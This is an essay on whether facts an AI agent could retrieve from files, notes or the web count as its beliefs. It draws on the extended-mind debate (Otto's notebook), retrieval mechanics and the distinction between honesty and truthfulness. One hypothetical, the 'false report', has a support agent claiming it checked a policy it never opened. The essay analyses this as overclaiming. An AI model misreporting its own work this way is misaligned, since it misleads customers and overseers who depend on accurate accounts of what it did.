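# Whether information an AI agent could look up counts as what it believes

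## What an AI agent stores, what it looks up, and what honesty asks of it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read and write files, and act on the results. It can look up far more information than it is processing at any one moment, including company documents, databases, its own earlier notes, and the web. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an agent believes information that it could look up but hasn't. The answer affects what honesty requires of an agent, because being honest usually means not asserting what one believes to be false.

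Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI support agent how long she has to return a laptop, and the agent answers "60 days". The correct figure is 30. It is in the shop's returns policy, a file the agent could have opened with a single tool call but didn't. The agent produced "60 days" from its weights, the numbers fixed in training that let a model answer without looking anything up. The training text may have included an older version of the policy, or the policies of many other shops.

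Small changes to the story make it more or less tempting to say the agent believed "30 days" all along. In all six versions here, the agent tells the customer 60 days.

| Name | Where the figure of 30 days is | What the agent has done with it |
|---|---|---|
| The unopened file | In the policy file, one tool call away | Nothing |
| The dropped file | In the policy file | Read it earlier in the session; the text has since dropped out of what the model has before it |
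| The open file | In the policy file, and in the text now before the model | Read it a moment ago |
| The old note | In a note among the agent's own files | Wrote the note last week and has not reread it |
| The web page | On a public page that a search tool could find | Nothing |
| The false report | In the policy file | Nothing, yet the agent tells the customer "I checked, it is 60 days" |

Unlike the other reports, the false one contains two claims, one about the return period and one about what the agent did. The second is false whether or not the file's contents count as the agent's beliefs, because the agent made no call to open the file. An agent is overclaiming when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do.

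### How information reaches an agent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that surrounds the model and controls how it runs. The distinction matters here because the harness, not the model, opens files.

When the customer's question arrives, the harness combines the standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the question into one long text, called the context. The model computes its next output only from its weights and the context. That output may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a short piece of text naming a tool and what to do with it, such as "read the returns policy". The harness carries out any tool call, adds the returned text to the context, and runs the model again. The words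 "30 days" can affect what the model writes only after the harness has added them to the context. In the case of the unopened file, the model's first output was the reply, so the loop stopped without a tool call.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, lists the limited length of the context and the weak or absent memory between sessions among the main gaps that external stores fill. (A store is any collection outside the weights and the context that the agent can query.) When a session runs long, the harness may cut or summarize its earlier parts, which is how the dropped file comes about. The model is then in nearly the same position as if it had never read the policy, except for whatever a summary preserves. Zhou and colleagues describe a persistent store as turning recall into recognition, because the model only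 has to use a fact put in front of it instead of regenerating the fact from its weights. The old note is a partial remedy of this kind, since something must first fetch it.

Zhou and colleagues also treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and they decline to commit to the stronger philosophical claim that a mind can extend into its tools. So the engineering leaves open whether an agent believes what it could look up. A developer can paste the returns policy into the standing instructions or leave it in a file, and will probably choose based on cost and reliability. It would be a little surprising if that choice also determined what the agent believes, though one of the views about belief implies roughly that.

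### Why a search can miss what is there

An agent can easily find a file with an obvious name. But a larger shop may have thousands of pages of documents, and its agent will often search them using a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning. Software first converts the documents to plain text and cuts them into passages, usually with a small overlap. A separate model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. This model is trained so that passages with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

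When the agent searches, the same model turns the query into a vector *q*. The store compares *q* with the vector *d* of a passage by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions count. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Comparing the query with every passage would be slow, so large stores use approximate methods that search only the regions most likely to hold a match. A slower and more accurate model may then reorder the candidates before the harness puts the best few into the context. The sample code from van Duijn and colleagues fetches 200 candidates and keeps 8.

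An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the query "How long do I have to return a laptop?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A passage about how to pack a laptop for return has (0.6, 0.8), and a line from the policy, "Portable computers: 30 days from delivery", has (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the scores are 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the packing advice and 0.8 for the policy line. If the harness keeps only the top passage, the agent gets the packing advice without the 30-day limit.

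The agent may also fail to find the fact for other reasons. Splitting the document into passages may separate the heading "Laptops" from the figure beneath it. Vectors capture meaning better than they capture exact numbers and product codes, so van Duijn and colleagues recommend keeping a keyword index alongside them. An approximate search may also miss the nearest passage.

The agent may also not search at all. In some designs the model decides when to retrieve, for instance when its confidence falls below a threshold. Van Duijn and colleagues report that this saves time and often improves answers. But if the model in the laptop case is wrongly confident of 60 days, it won't search. "The agent could have looked it up" therefore covers cases ranging from a file that one obvious call would retrieve to a passage that several sensible searches would miss.

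### Occurrent belief, dispositional belief and readiness to believe

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, which typically disposes us to act as if it were true. Most of the time, we aren't using most of our beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought. His belief is occurrent while he is having the thought and dispositional the rest of the time, when he still holds it but isn't using it. On a common picture, memory is a kind of warehouse, where a stored representation is a dispositional belief that becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves it for use. An AI agent with stored files closely resembles this picture, which is a large part of why someone might think those files are beliefs.

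Frise (2018) points out in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* that philosophers use "occurrent" in two ways. Some call a belief occurrent when it is conscious, and others when it is active, meaning that it is playing a part in reasoning or action, consciously or not. Frise adopts the second sense, which is more usable for AI agents because it doesn't require settling whether a language model is conscious. In that sense, "30 days" could be an occurrent belief only in the open file, and even that is open to doubt, since the agent went on to say 60.

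Rose and Schaffer (2012) argue in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* that a stored fact can be available enough to count as a belief even when panic blocks recall. They describe dispositional belief as "information available to mind for endorsement" and give the example of Kate, a student who has memorized the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. In the last minute of the exam she panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer think she has believed it throughout, because she stored the date when she studied, it guides her guess, and the panic only masks her disposition to recall it, much as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when something strikes it.

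An agent whose search misses the right passage is somewhat like Kate, which suggests that a failed search does not by itself show that the agent lacks the belief. But Kate had learned the date and accepted it. The agent at least had the figure in its context once in the cases of the dropped file and the old note, but never in those of the unopened file and the web page.

Those two versions look more like a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a new belief on meeting the information. A woman holding a sealed letter from her bank will believe her balance is $400 as soon as she reads it, but she does not believe it yet. Frise draws a similar distinction within human memory, which psychologists now think reconstructs its contents more than it replays them. What memory stores enables people to think many things they have never thought, and it would be absurd to count all of them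 as already believed. At most, people are disposed to believe them. This argument depends on the view that a belief requires an actual mental representation. If a belief is instead roughly a bundle of dispositions, as some philosophers hold, the distinction is harder to draw, and there is a stronger case for counting what is in the unopened file as believed.

The file's contents don't count as implicit beliefs either. People believe that there are fewer than 10 planets, fewer than 11, and so on, without storing each belief, because each follows quickly from something they do store. The agent can't derive "30 days" from anything in its weights, however long it reasons without the file.

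### Honesty, truthfulness and the verdict on the agent

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs, and the question about stores is which beliefs an agent has. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, thought it unclear whether the models of that time had any, but expected talk of beliefs to become useful as systems grew more sophisticated. They suggest that good ascriptions of belief would predict what a system does when it is acting competently, and would correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behavior.

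Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness, which people often confuse. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. "60 days" is untruthful in all six versions, as the customer who comes back on day 45 will find out. Judging whether it is honest requires knowing what the agent believes, which is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard for AI systems.

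Lying has a narrower definition. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by telling someone else something the speaker believes is false, intending the listener to believe it.

If the policy file counts as one of the agent's beliefs, the agent has asserted something it believed was false, which is one of the main elements of a lie. But the weights still yield "60 days", so the agent would seem to believe that as well. Some theories of human belief allow for this. On the fragmented models that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, a mind keeps its beliefs in separate compartments, and a change in one need not reach the others. An agent divided in this way meets Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty, since it does believe "60 days", but it isn't honest in the everyday sense,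 because it also believes that what it said is false.

Evans and colleagues describe a similar human case. A company's spokesperson tells the public something she believes but other staff know to be false. We might say that the company has lied even though she has not. Evans and colleagues expect future networks of AI systems to be more entangled than the company and its spokesperson, with no clear boundary around the speaker.

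Counting the file as belief also makes it hard to say where to stop. A notebook that its owner consults all day is very different from a public web page that the agent has never visited. The philosopher Palermos argues that, on a common-sense functionalist view of the mind, it is a small step from accepting dispositional beliefs to saying that we know the contents of our phones and of websites before we look at them. Palermos finds that unacceptable and explores the opposite extreme, on which only occurrent thoughts are beliefs. That view is also hard to accept, since people would stop believing their own addresses whenever they thought about something else.

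Suppose instead that the file is not a belief. The agent was then sincere but wrong, like a clerk who quotes last year's policy from memory. It did not lie about the return period, and an examiner who finds that the model answers "60 days" whenever anyone asks will find no dishonesty. If the agent is at fault, it is for not looking, which Evans and colleagues would judge under a separate standard of negligent falsehood, based partly on what information the system could access. In the false report, though, even this sincere agent also says, untruly, that it checked.

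## The view that stored information can be belief

The best-known argument that stored information can be belief comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares a man with a notebook to a woman named Inga. Both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Few would deny that she believed this before she recalled it, though until then her belief was dispositional.

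Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the exhibition, he opens the notebook, finds "53rd Street" and walks there. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. The entry is there when he needs it, and it guides what he does. They think that ruling the entry out because it lies outside his skin would assume the point in dispute. Otto has an extended belief, which is a dispositional belief partly made up of something outside the believer.

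The obvious reply is that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, and formed a belief about 53rd Street when he read it. The woman with the sealed letter from her bank comes to believe her balance is $400 in the same way. Clark and Chalmers answer that the reply makes for a worse explanation. We explain Inga's walk by her wish to see the exhibition and her belief about the address. Under the reply, we would explain Otto's walk by his wish, his belief that the museum is at the address in the notebook, and the fact that this address is 53rd Street. Otto uses the notebook for nearly everything, so we would have to mention it in explaining nearly everything he does. Clark and Chalmers call this "one step too many", since nobody adds a matching belief about her own memory when explaining what Inga does.

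In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defense of the argument, Clark reports that the most common response to Otto is still that he only has beliefs about what is in his notebook. Clark adds that Otto is so used to the notebook that he reaches for it without thinking, so these beliefs would be psychologically unreal as well as unnecessary. That may be less true of an AI agent, because to open a file such as the returns policy, the model has to name it in its tool call. Choosing the right file seems to take something like a belief about what is in it, so the kind of belief that Clark says Otto lacks may be real in many agents.

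Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward but has mistakenly written in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he believes the museum is there. Similarly, suppose two shops run copies of one AI agent with the same weights and context, but the agent's note about laptops reads "30 days" in one shop and "14 days" in the other. On this view, the copies could have different beliefs before either has opened its note.

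But the two Ottos end up on different streets, whereas both copies of the agent would tell the customer 60 days if neither looked up the figure. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook's contents among Otto's beliefs because those contents explain what he does. A figure the agent never retrieved doesn't explain this reply. At most, it helps explain the replies the agent gives when it does look.

They also consider several differences between Inga and Otto, and find them shallow. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read in the dark, but Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. Otto has to look at a page, but the Terminator in the film sees his memories displayed in front of him, and they are still memories. (Some critics reject the whole approach, because they think that relying on a tool, however heavily, doesn't make it part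 of a mind.)

Clark and Chalmers argue that we ought to use the word "believe" in a way that includes Otto, whether or not people ordinarily do, because this wider notion is more unified and explains more. Their argument doesn't settle which notion to use when judging honesty, since someone could accept the wider one in a theory of the mind and still use the ordinary one to decide who is lying.

### The four conditions

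Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook such a clear case:

1. **Constant use.** When the information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. **Easy access.** He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. **Automatic endorsement.** When he retrieves something, he takes it as true without further check.
4. **Earlier conscious endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

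Clark and Chalmers regard the first three conditions as crucial but have doubts about the fourth, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without having consciously accepted it. They also note that the first and fourth conditions seem to make belief depend partly on history. Anyone who dislikes that result can drop the fourth and read the first as a condition on what the believer is now disposed to do. Clark later restates the list without the fourth condition.

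A store can meet these conditions to different degrees. If a person often says "I don't know" without opening her Filofax, its contents count less clearly among her beliefs. Clark and Chalmers are also much less willing to ascribe a standing belief to someone who consults a guidebook once. They say that Lucy, a woman whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, still believes what she can retrieve. They would be more reluctant to say this if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results. An agent that depends on an unreliable search of a vector store is much like Lucy in this second case.

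Clark and Chalmers think information on the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions for belief, unless the user is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them, and trusting. Certain files on a person's own computer may qualify. Clark later similarly ruled out a book in one's home library and Google on a phone, the latter because people don't automatically endorse what it returns. Even Otto's notebook would stop counting if he noticed that someone was altering it and began to treat its entries with caution. Clark and Chalmers allow that cases in between may have no definite answer, or that the answer may depend on the standards being applied when someone asks.

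### Agents whose memories are text files

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue without relying on Otto that some AI agents have beliefs. Their main example is a group of agents that live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent keeps a "memory stream", a long record in English of its observations, plans and more general conclusions. Because the stream is long, the language model rates memories for importance and relevance, and the program feeds the selected ones back to the model when it plans the agent's day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

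Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence to that effect. They then check the proposal against the main theories of belief:

- Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The party planner behaves like this.
- Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make good rational sense of its behavior. Without the goal of a party, the planner's many conversations would have little to connect them.
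- Representationalists hold that a belief is a representation with the right content and the right causal powers. The sentences in the stream have meanings, and they affect what the agent does.
- Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system, so the verdict depends on the role. If everyday ideas about belief fix it, the sentences seem to qualify, since developers designed them to work that way.

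On some theories of belief, an AI agent may not fully believe anything, whatever information it stores. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines belief partly by dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness could be a borderline believer at best. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role that scientific study finds it plays in human minds, and an AI agent is built so differently from a human that it may have no state that plays this role.

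Most of a long memory stream is outside the context at any moment, so this argument covers stored information that the agent isn't using. But the Smallville agents wrote most of their memories themselves, and the program routinely consults the stream, so these memories come close to meeting the fourth and first conditions. The argument gives much less support to the idea that an agent believes whatever is in a file it merely has permission to open.

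On the dispositional theory, the laptop case even looks like evidence that the agent does not believe the figure is 30 days. An agent that believed this and wanted to give the customer the right figure would be disposed to say 30. If the agent says 60 whenever anyone asks, it has the dispositions of something that believes 60. The representationalist argument has a similar gap, because the line in the policy file has a meaning but has not yet affected the agent.

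### When a store belongs to the system

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) applies the idea of the extended mind to file systems. Mainen treats the model as a reader that can see only one page at a time. To find an item among *N* pages in random order, the model has to read (*N* + 1)/2 pages on average. With an index that has *b* branches at each level, it needs at most log<sub>*b*</sub> *N* reads, rounded up, plus one for the page itself. In one test, GPT-4o-mini looked up random codes among 500 items stored ten to a page. It read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with an index.

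Mainen concludes that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not just a model with a tool, because the files do the same job that a larger context would. This holds only if the agent actually consults the files and treats them as authoritative. A model that "already knows" the answer and ignores the index is closed off from the files again, as happened in some of Mainen's own tests on familiar subjects. That is a fair description of the laptop agent, so on Mainen's account the policy file was not part of the system that produced the 60-day reply.

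If files make a system more capable, it would still take a further argument to show that the system believes what is in them. A good library makes a historian more capable, but she doesn't believe everything in its books.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, tested the comparison with Otto on their own system, Digital Andy, which combines a GPT model with a vector store of 58 of Clark's publications. When asked "Who is Otto?", the model gave the Germanic origins of the name without the store, but correctly described the man with the notebook when it had the store. But it also answered correctly without the store when instructed to answer as Andy Clark, so its weights must already have contained some of the same information.

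Otto presumably has no usable memory of the address apart from his notebook, but Smart and colleagues think the comparison holds despite this overlap, as long as the retrieved text shapes the answer. Inga could also keep a notebook, and it would count if she relied on it as Otto does, but not if she read the entry and then went with her own memory. The laptop agent is further from Otto than Inga is in either case, because its weights and the file disagree and it relied on its weights without reading the file. If Otto firmly but mistakenly remembered that the museum was on 51st Street, and walked there without opening his notebook, it would be strange to insist that he believed it was on 53rd.

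Smart and colleagues raise a second difficulty. Otto opens his own notebook, but in Digital Andy a separate application searches and the model passively receives the results. Smart, the lead author, concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though the three don't all agree on how much this matters. The difficulty doesn't arise for agents that decide for themselves when to search, and Smart and colleagues leave open whether those agents have extended minds. The difficulty also depends on treating the model alone as the possible believer. If the believer is the whole agent, model and harness together, a search by the harness is the agent's own search.

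### How fast a store has to be

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, translate the requirements of constant use and easy access into a limit on how long a lookup can take. If every lookup causes a noticeable delay, developers will limit lookups, and the agent will often act without consulting its store. They therefore calculate how many lookups an agent has time for in each step, meaning each run of the model.

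Let *r* be the time the model spends reasoning in a step, *c* the time one lookup takes, and *f* the number of lookups per step. Let β be the largest share of the total time that the developer is willing to spend on memory. The lookups take *fc* out of a total of *r* + *fc*, so *fc* can be at most β(*r* + *fc*). Solving for *f* gives the largest affordable number:

*f*<sub>max</sub> = β/(1 − β) × *r*/*c*

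Suppose that a step takes one second without lookups, and that lookups may use 10% of the total time. The agent then has 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, seconds for lookups per step. Khan and Lipizzi report that a lookup takes 116.6 microseconds if the store runs inside the agent's own process and a small local model turns queries into vectors. The agent can therefore make 0.111/0.0001166, or about 953, lookups per step. If a network service makes the vectors instead, a lookup takes about 202 milliseconds, which allows 0.55 lookups per step. If the store is also in the cloud, a lookup takes about 312 milliseconds, which allows 0.36 lookups per step, or roughly one every three steps.

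They also tested whether speed alone changes what an agent does. Their agent sorted through 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates of earlier ones. Before each investigation, code checked a store to see whether the agent had already done it. These checks could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn. With the fast store, the agent repeated none of the 12 duplicates. When each lookup took 110 milliseconds, no check fit within the limit, and the agent repeated an average of 7.2 duplicates. With a simpler design, which loaded the store's contents into the context at the start of each turn, the agent repeated about 0.5 duplicates on average, nearly matching the fast store. Speed therefore matters most when the agent needs facts that change within a turn.

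Fast access alone isn't enough to make stored information a belief. According to Khan and Lipizzi, automatic endorsement depends on how developers build the loop, as does the part of the first condition that requires the agent to actually use the store. In the alert task, the code checks the store before every investigation and blocks any duplicate it finds, so the agent can't skip the check or ignore the result. In another of their tasks, the model chose when to look and hardly ever did, although the store was just as fast.

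This speed limit is a test for working memory, not for belief in general. Otto takes seconds to find a page, so his notebook fails the test, and Khan and Lipizzi classify it as long-term memory. This is consistent with Clark and Chalmers, who never said that his belief was in use before he looked. A slow store can therefore still hold beliefs. Speed is hardly an obstacle in the laptop case. Even the slowest of the three arrangements would delay the reply by only about a third of a second, plus the time for another run of the model, and the customer would probably rather wait.

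### Testing the shop's stores

Applying the four conditions to the laptop case requires a small change to the fourth. Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question, so it is enough here that the agent took the information as true at some earlier time. The first condition concerns the agent's habits, which aren't described in the story. One failure to look doesn't show that the agent fails this condition, since Otto might occasionally answer without opening his notebook.

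| Store | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Earlier endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own note | Met if the agent usually reads its notes before answering | Met if the note is easy to find | Likely, unless the agent rechecks old notes | Met, since the agent wrote the figure down as true |
| The policy file, read earlier in the session | Met if the agent usually reopens the policy before answering | Met, one tool call | Likely, since it is the shop's official policy | Partly met, since the agent accepted the figure but others put it there |
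| The policy file, never opened | Doubtful, since the agent has never used it | Met, one tool call | Likely once the agent reads it | Not met |
| The public web page | Not met | Weak, since a search may miss it | Weak, since web pages are often wrong or out of date | Not met |

The open file isn't in the table because its figure is already in the context. The false report involves the same unopened policy file as the third row.

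The agent's own note comes closest to Otto's notebook. A note from last week could be out of date, so a careful developer might have the agent check old notes against the current policy before relying on them. This would probably make the agent more accurate, but it might also weaken the case for counting the notes as beliefs, because the agent would then be treating them as Otto treats his notebook once he suspects tampering.

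The public page meets the criteria least well, much like Google on a phone. It would meet them better if a developer built the agent to search the web before every reply and accept the first result, but that would make a poor support agent. It would also suggest that the agent already believes many pages it has never seen, and this kind of result makes Palermos and others wary of extended belief.

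The policy file that the agent has never opened is harder to judge. If we require all four conditions, its contents aren't among the agent's beliefs, because the agent never accepted them. If we drop the fourth, as Clark and Chalmers allow, the answer depends mostly on the agent's habits. Suppose the agent has always opened the relevant policy before answering questions about delivery or repairs, and now someone asks it about returns for the first time. It has never used this particular file, but it relies on the folder much as Otto relies on his notebook. Other people wrote the file, but that needn't rule it out. Clark and Chalmers think that a person's secretary or accountant could hold some of her beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and access.

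One difficulty with this view is that if the manager changed the limit from 30 days to 14 overnight, the agent would believe the new figure by morning without having processed it. Clark and Chalmers give no categorical answer to whether a person believes what is on the page in front of her before she reads it, or whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook. Clark's verdict on the book in the home library suggests that the contents of an unread file normally don't count as beliefs.

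Now suppose another agent rarely opens any policy and answers almost everything from its weights. For this agent the file fails the first condition too, so "30 days" is not among its beliefs on any version of the view. This is awkward for anyone who wants to base a standard of honesty on extended belief. The careful agent, which slipped once, may have contradicted its own belief, while the careless agent was only wrong. The more an agent neglects its files, the fewer of their contents it believes, so the less often its statements can conflict with its beliefs. Anyone who thinks the careless agent is more at fault must blame it for something other than dishonesty.

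## The view that belief stays with the part that speaks

The careful agent and the careless one have different habits, but neither had the returns policy in its context when it told the customer "60 days". Critics of extended belief think this matters more than the habits do. In their view, a speaker believes only what is already in the part of it that produces the words, and anything outside that part is something it could still learn. In an AI agent, the part that speaks is the model, working from its weights and context. (Some honesty tests draw the line here too, by comparing a model's statements with what the model itself judges to be true.)

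### What the agent would accept if it read it

The woman with the sealed letter from her bank has a disposition to believe that her balance is $400, but not yet a dispositional belief. The philosopher Robert Audi drew this distinction in 1994. The two states are easy to confuse because someone in either state may give the same answer a moment later. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, argues that philosophers have misapplied the related distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief and that, as a result, many now accept an "overpermissive account" of what people believe.

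Under Audi's distinction, the agent doesn't believe what is in a file it hasn't opened. It would accept "30 days" if it read the policy, but so would a new employee, and nobody would say she already believes everything in the staff handbook. Making the file quicker to open or more reliable only makes the agent more ready to form the belief.

Automatic endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers regard as crucial, seems to be a readiness of the same kind. In the comments on Aizawa's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on the Brains blog, Chalmers said that by "endorse" they mean, more or less, "occurrently believe". So an agent that automatically endorses what it retrieves will form an occurrent belief when it reads the text. Chalmers saw nothing wrong with using occurrent belief to explain dispositional belief. But the sealed letter case also meets this condition, so the other conditions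 have to explain why Otto has a belief and the woman doesn't.

The agent's own note is a harder case because the agent accepted the figure of 30 days when it wrote the note. It formed the belief then, and the dispute is over whether it still has that belief. A strict critic would say that it doesn't. Writing the note didn't change the model's weights, and when the harness fetches the note, the model reads it just as it would read a message from a stranger. If someone had forged the same note in the same format, the model couldn't tell the difference. On this account, the agent forms a new belief each time it reads the note.

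The best reply is that human memory may not meet this standard either. Frise describes how memory changes information at three stages. When people first take in information, they keep mostly the gist and interpret it in light of what they already know. The information changes again as it enters long-term storage. What people recall also depends on the occasion, so a leading question can add details that were never there. Their confidence in a memory also comes partly from the circumstances of recall, so nothing in storage guarantees that they will accept what they remember. Frise concludes that if believing something requires a stored representation of it, people have no stored beliefs.

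A few well-memorized facts may survive unchanged, as Frise allows, and Inga's "53rd Street" could be one of them. But it would be odd if these were the only things people believed while thinking of something else. To say that people have ordinary stored beliefs, we probably have to count a belief as kept when past learning reliably produces the right answer later. The agent's note can meet that standard, and its wording comes back exactly as the agent wrote it, but the unopened file can't, because the agent never learned anything from it. So Audi's distinction is a strong argument against counting the unopened file as belief and a much weaker one against counting the note.

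### Beliefs that change together

Daniel Weiskopf argues in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* that even Otto's own entries aren't beliefs, because they don't change when he learns something relevant. Someone who believes that Sam and Max are married will usually believe that they live at the same address. If she hears that they have divorced, she'll probably revise both beliefs, often without effort. Weiskopf calls this informational integration, meaning that a change in one set of mental states causes appropriate changes in related ones.

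Weiskopf's main example is Waldo, who has a milder memory problem than Otto and writes down only some of what he learns. He has written in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte. He then hears that the city has demolished the museum, and he remembers this without writing it down. Someone who kept all of this in her head would stop believing both earlier claims, but Waldo's notebook still contains them.

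The same thing can happen in the shop. Suppose the agent has made two notes:

- "Laptops: 30 days from delivery."
- "Ms. Ortiz's laptop, delivered March 2, can come back until April 1."

On March 10 the manager tells the agent that the limit is now 14 days, including for laptops already delivered. A human clerk who had believed both notes would stop believing the first, and if Ms. Ortiz called, the clerk would work out that her deadline was now March 16. The agent can do this too while the manager's message is in its context. But its notes still contain the 30-day limit and the April 1 deadline. If the session ends and Ms. Ortiz writes the next day, the agent may open the note about her order and give her the wrong date. Correcting the first note wouldn't prevent this, because the two notes aren't connected.

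Weiskopf thinks this matters because we ascribe beliefs partly to predict how people will respond to news. When we tell a friend that the museum is gone, we expect her to change her plans. If we say the agent believes the limit is 14 days, and also count its notes as beliefs, we can't tell which date it will give Ms. Ortiz. Other philosophers also hold that whether a state is a belief depends partly on how it changes. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, reports a widely held view that a mental state must respond to evidence in some way to be a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define belief partly by the regularities in how people acquire, store and change it.

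People do cling to some beliefs whatever the evidence. Weiskopf answers that beliefs are normally open to revision when the believer herself sees that new information is relevant, and that a few exceptions don't change this. Waldo's notebook, by contrast, routinely fails to update.

Weiskopf's own concessions provide the best reply. Waldo could go through his whole notebook each time he learned something and correct every entry it affected. Weiskopf accepts that the entries might then be beliefs, since it matters only that the updates happen, not how. But this would take so much work that perhaps nobody does it. Weiskopf also imagines Wanda, whose electronic memory is outside her body but constantly linked to her brain. The device updates along with the rest of her memory, so its contents are much better candidates for beliefs than Otto's entries.

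Software can do routinely what is laborious for Waldo. A developer could have the agent search for related notes whenever it learns of a change and rewrite any that are out of date. The search might miss the note about Ms. Ortiz, which doesn't mention a general limit, but people miss such connections too. Integration is therefore a good reason not to count unmaintained notes as beliefs, but it doesn't show that a store could never contain beliefs.

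The weights have a similar problem. They don't change while the agent is working, so the manager's message doesn't alter whatever produced "60 days". In the next session, if neither the message nor a note is in the context, the model may well say 60 again. The agent can cross out a note, but it usually can't edit its weights. If the note isn't a belief because it stays as written, it's hard to see why an equally fixed "60 days" in the weights should be one. Only the model processing its context clearly passes the test, since a new fact there can change its answers to many related questions.

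Someone who thinks the agent's beliefs are in its weights could compare it to a woman with severe amnesia who learned long ago that the museum was on 53rd Street. When told that the museum is gone, she understands and changes her plans, but an hour later she has forgotten and says "53rd Street" again. Most of us would still say she believes the museum is there. But if her old belief counts as a belief even though it doesn't update, we need some other reason not to count what is written in Waldo's notebook.

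### Connected to a mind, or part of one

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers mistake a cause of a belief for a part of it. As Farkas (2015) reports in *Belief may not be a necessary condition for knowledge*, they hold that the entry in Otto's notebook causes his belief about 53rd Street but isn't part of it. A lamp in a gallery helps a visitor see a painting, but many people would hesitate to call the lamp part of her mind. In the laptop case, the unopened file didn't even cause a belief, because its text never reached the context.

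Adams and Aizawa also give reasons for excluding the notebook from the mind. One is that written words have meaning only because people use them in certain ways, whereas mental states must have meaning of their own. Another is that arithmetic on paper relies on different mechanisms from arithmetic in the head, so the two shouldn't count as the same mental process. Weiskopf doesn't rely on this second reason, since something could update its beliefs by a different method from ours and still have beliefs.

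The objection has some force in Otto's case, where we already have a rough idea of where he ends and the notebook begins. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, because the weights are themselves a file that a computer loads, and the harness assembles the context afresh for each run, often from other files. If the harness always inserts a certain note, that note is in the same position as the standing instructions. Before we can say that a file only causes the agent's beliefs, we need a way to decide what belongs to the agent. Requiring mental states to have meaning of their own may not help, because it is disputable whether anything inside a language model meets that requirement, and a strict version of it could leave the agent with no beliefs.

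The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that Otto and his notebook are too easily separated to form one lasting cognitive system. But the notes may last longer than any other part of an AI agent. The context usually disappears when the session ends, and the shop can replace the model with a newer one while keeping the notes.

Farkas suggests that we might have more reason to say Otto knows the address than to say he believes it. If someone asks whether you know a friend's phone number, you might say "sure" while reaching for your phone. Knowledge already depends on things outside us, such as the light by which we see, so it's less strange to let it depend on a notebook. This could explain why it seems natural to say a support agent "knows" the shop's policies, even if it has no such beliefs. But Farkas limits the proposal to beings who are already capable of knowledge, and takes humans to be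 the only candidates. The proposal also fits the laptop agent badly, because an agent that answers "60 days" isn't a reliable source on laptop returns.

Brie Gertler starts by agreeing with Clark and Chalmers. In *Overextending the mind?* (2007), Gertler accepts that Otto's notes play much the same role as information in an ordinary memory. An earlier draft, *The Narrow Mind*, reconstructs their argument from three main premises:

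1. Otto's notes play the same role in explaining what he does as stored beliefs in his head would.
2. Stored beliefs in his head are mental states.
3. Anything that plays the same role as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states.

It follows that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Gertler finds the consequences of this so implausible that she concludes one of the premises must be false, and she rejects the second. She holds that only occurrent states are, strictly speaking, mental, and that stored information counts as mental only in a derivative sense, because it can produce or shape them.

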